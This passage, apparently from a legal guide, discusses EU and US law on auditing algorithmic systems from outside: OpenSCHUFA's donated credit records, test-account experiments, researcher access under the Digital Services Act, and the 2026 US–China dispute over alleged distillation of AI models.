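A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so if a user publishes a model's answers, the developer can't enforce its terms of use against a stranger who studies those answers. Even against a user who breaks the terms, the usual remedies are closing the account and claiming damages, and it is difficult to prove what a harmless test cost the developer.

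Broad bans can also apply to customers who have a legal duty to test. A developer could treat the CV-screening firm's tests with altered CVs as automated reverse-engineering. A court might well read the ban narrowly, but the risk is one more reason for the firm to get express permission in its written agreement with the developer.

### An audit from outside

In 2018 AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, two non-profit organisations, started OpenSCHUFA to investigate the secret scoring method of the German credit agency SCHUFA. They asked people to request their own records from the agency and donate them for analysis.

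This approach avoids most of the legal problems. The volunteers had a right to see their data and could share it, and the organisers did not break into a system or accept terms of use that banned the study. Inferring part of a formula from lawfully obtained records looks much more like independent discovery than theft, and Article 3 also permits independent discovery.

The scientific problems are harder to avoid. People who volunteer for such a project may differ from the rest of the population, for instance because they have had trouble getting credit. The organisers also cannot change one fact about a person and keep the others fixed, so if people who move often have lower scores, the cause could be the moves or something else these people have in common. Organisers can find wrong data and suspicious patterns in donated records, but they can rarely establish how the model produces a score.

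A researcher with direct access to a recommendation system can run a controlled experiment, for example by setting up test accounts that differ only in stated age and comparing what the platform shows them. However, the platform's terms may forbid false profiles and automated browsing, so this method carries more legal risk than less rigorous ones.

The Digital Services Act removes part of that risk. Article 40(12) requires the largest platforms to give eligible researchers access to publicly available data for studying systemic risks. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly because its terms barred such researchers from collecting public data themselves. This right of access doesn't clearly extend to the private feeds of test accounts, and it doesn't apply to a credit agency or a hiring tool.

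A researcher can reduce the remaining risk by collecting only what her research question requires. To show that a tool penalises parental leave, she needs to publish the difference in rejection rates and her method, not a working copy of the tool. Even if her findings include a trade secret, Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive protects the disclosure if it reveals illegal activity and she acted in the general public interest. Unlawful discrimination should qualify, but a merely inaccurate model might not.

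### The distillation dispute

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but allege that the companies evaded regional restrictions and safeguards, broke terms of use and extracted models' reasoning, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

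China rejected this the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed the country's progress to its own technological strength, according to Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. That article, published in the state-run *Global Times*, also objects that the advisory provided no evidence. The ministry had already said in July that many US companies distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

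Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation of US models had become common in industry. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material. But published papers don't prove that companies used false accounts, or that the government knew.

The advisory's dates also conflict. It states that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The claim can't be right as written, though the agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

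People also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Breaking a company's terms isn't necessarily theft. Lee (2026) argues in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that the legal outcome depends on how the distiller gained access to the teacher model and which contracts or laws limited that access. LawAI, a research institute, considers patents a poor fit and rules out copyright because distillation doesn't copy a model's code and AI outputs have no author without enough human involvement. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation to lawful reverse-engineering and calls contract law "the real battleground".

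The trade secret question has come up in the US, where the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in February 2025. OpenEvidence alleged that extracting data from its AI was both misappropriation of trade secrets and breach of contract (Patently-O, *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, 2025). A US ruling wouldn't bind European courts.

Under EU law, a rival that used one paid account in its own name to train a competing model would probably have broken a valid contract, but the developer would struggle to prove that the rival had acquired a trade secret. If the rival had used thousands of false accounts, its conduct would look dishonest under Article 4 of the Trade Secrets Directive, but the developer would still have to identify the secret that the rival obtained. The contract claim is simpler, though it may be worth little if the account holder is a shell company abroad.

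The dispute could also affect European firms that build on the accused companies' models. Article 4(5) of the Trade Secrets Directive makes it unlawful to sell or import goods that significantly benefit from a stolen secret if the seller or importer knew, or should have known, about the theft. It isn't settled whether a downloaded model counts as "goods", and an accusation by a foreign government doesn't establish that anyone stole a secret. The firm with the CV-screening tool can therefore still choose an open Chinese model for access to its weights and reasoning. But the firm should record where the model came from, follow the court cases and keep its tests ready to run on a replacement.
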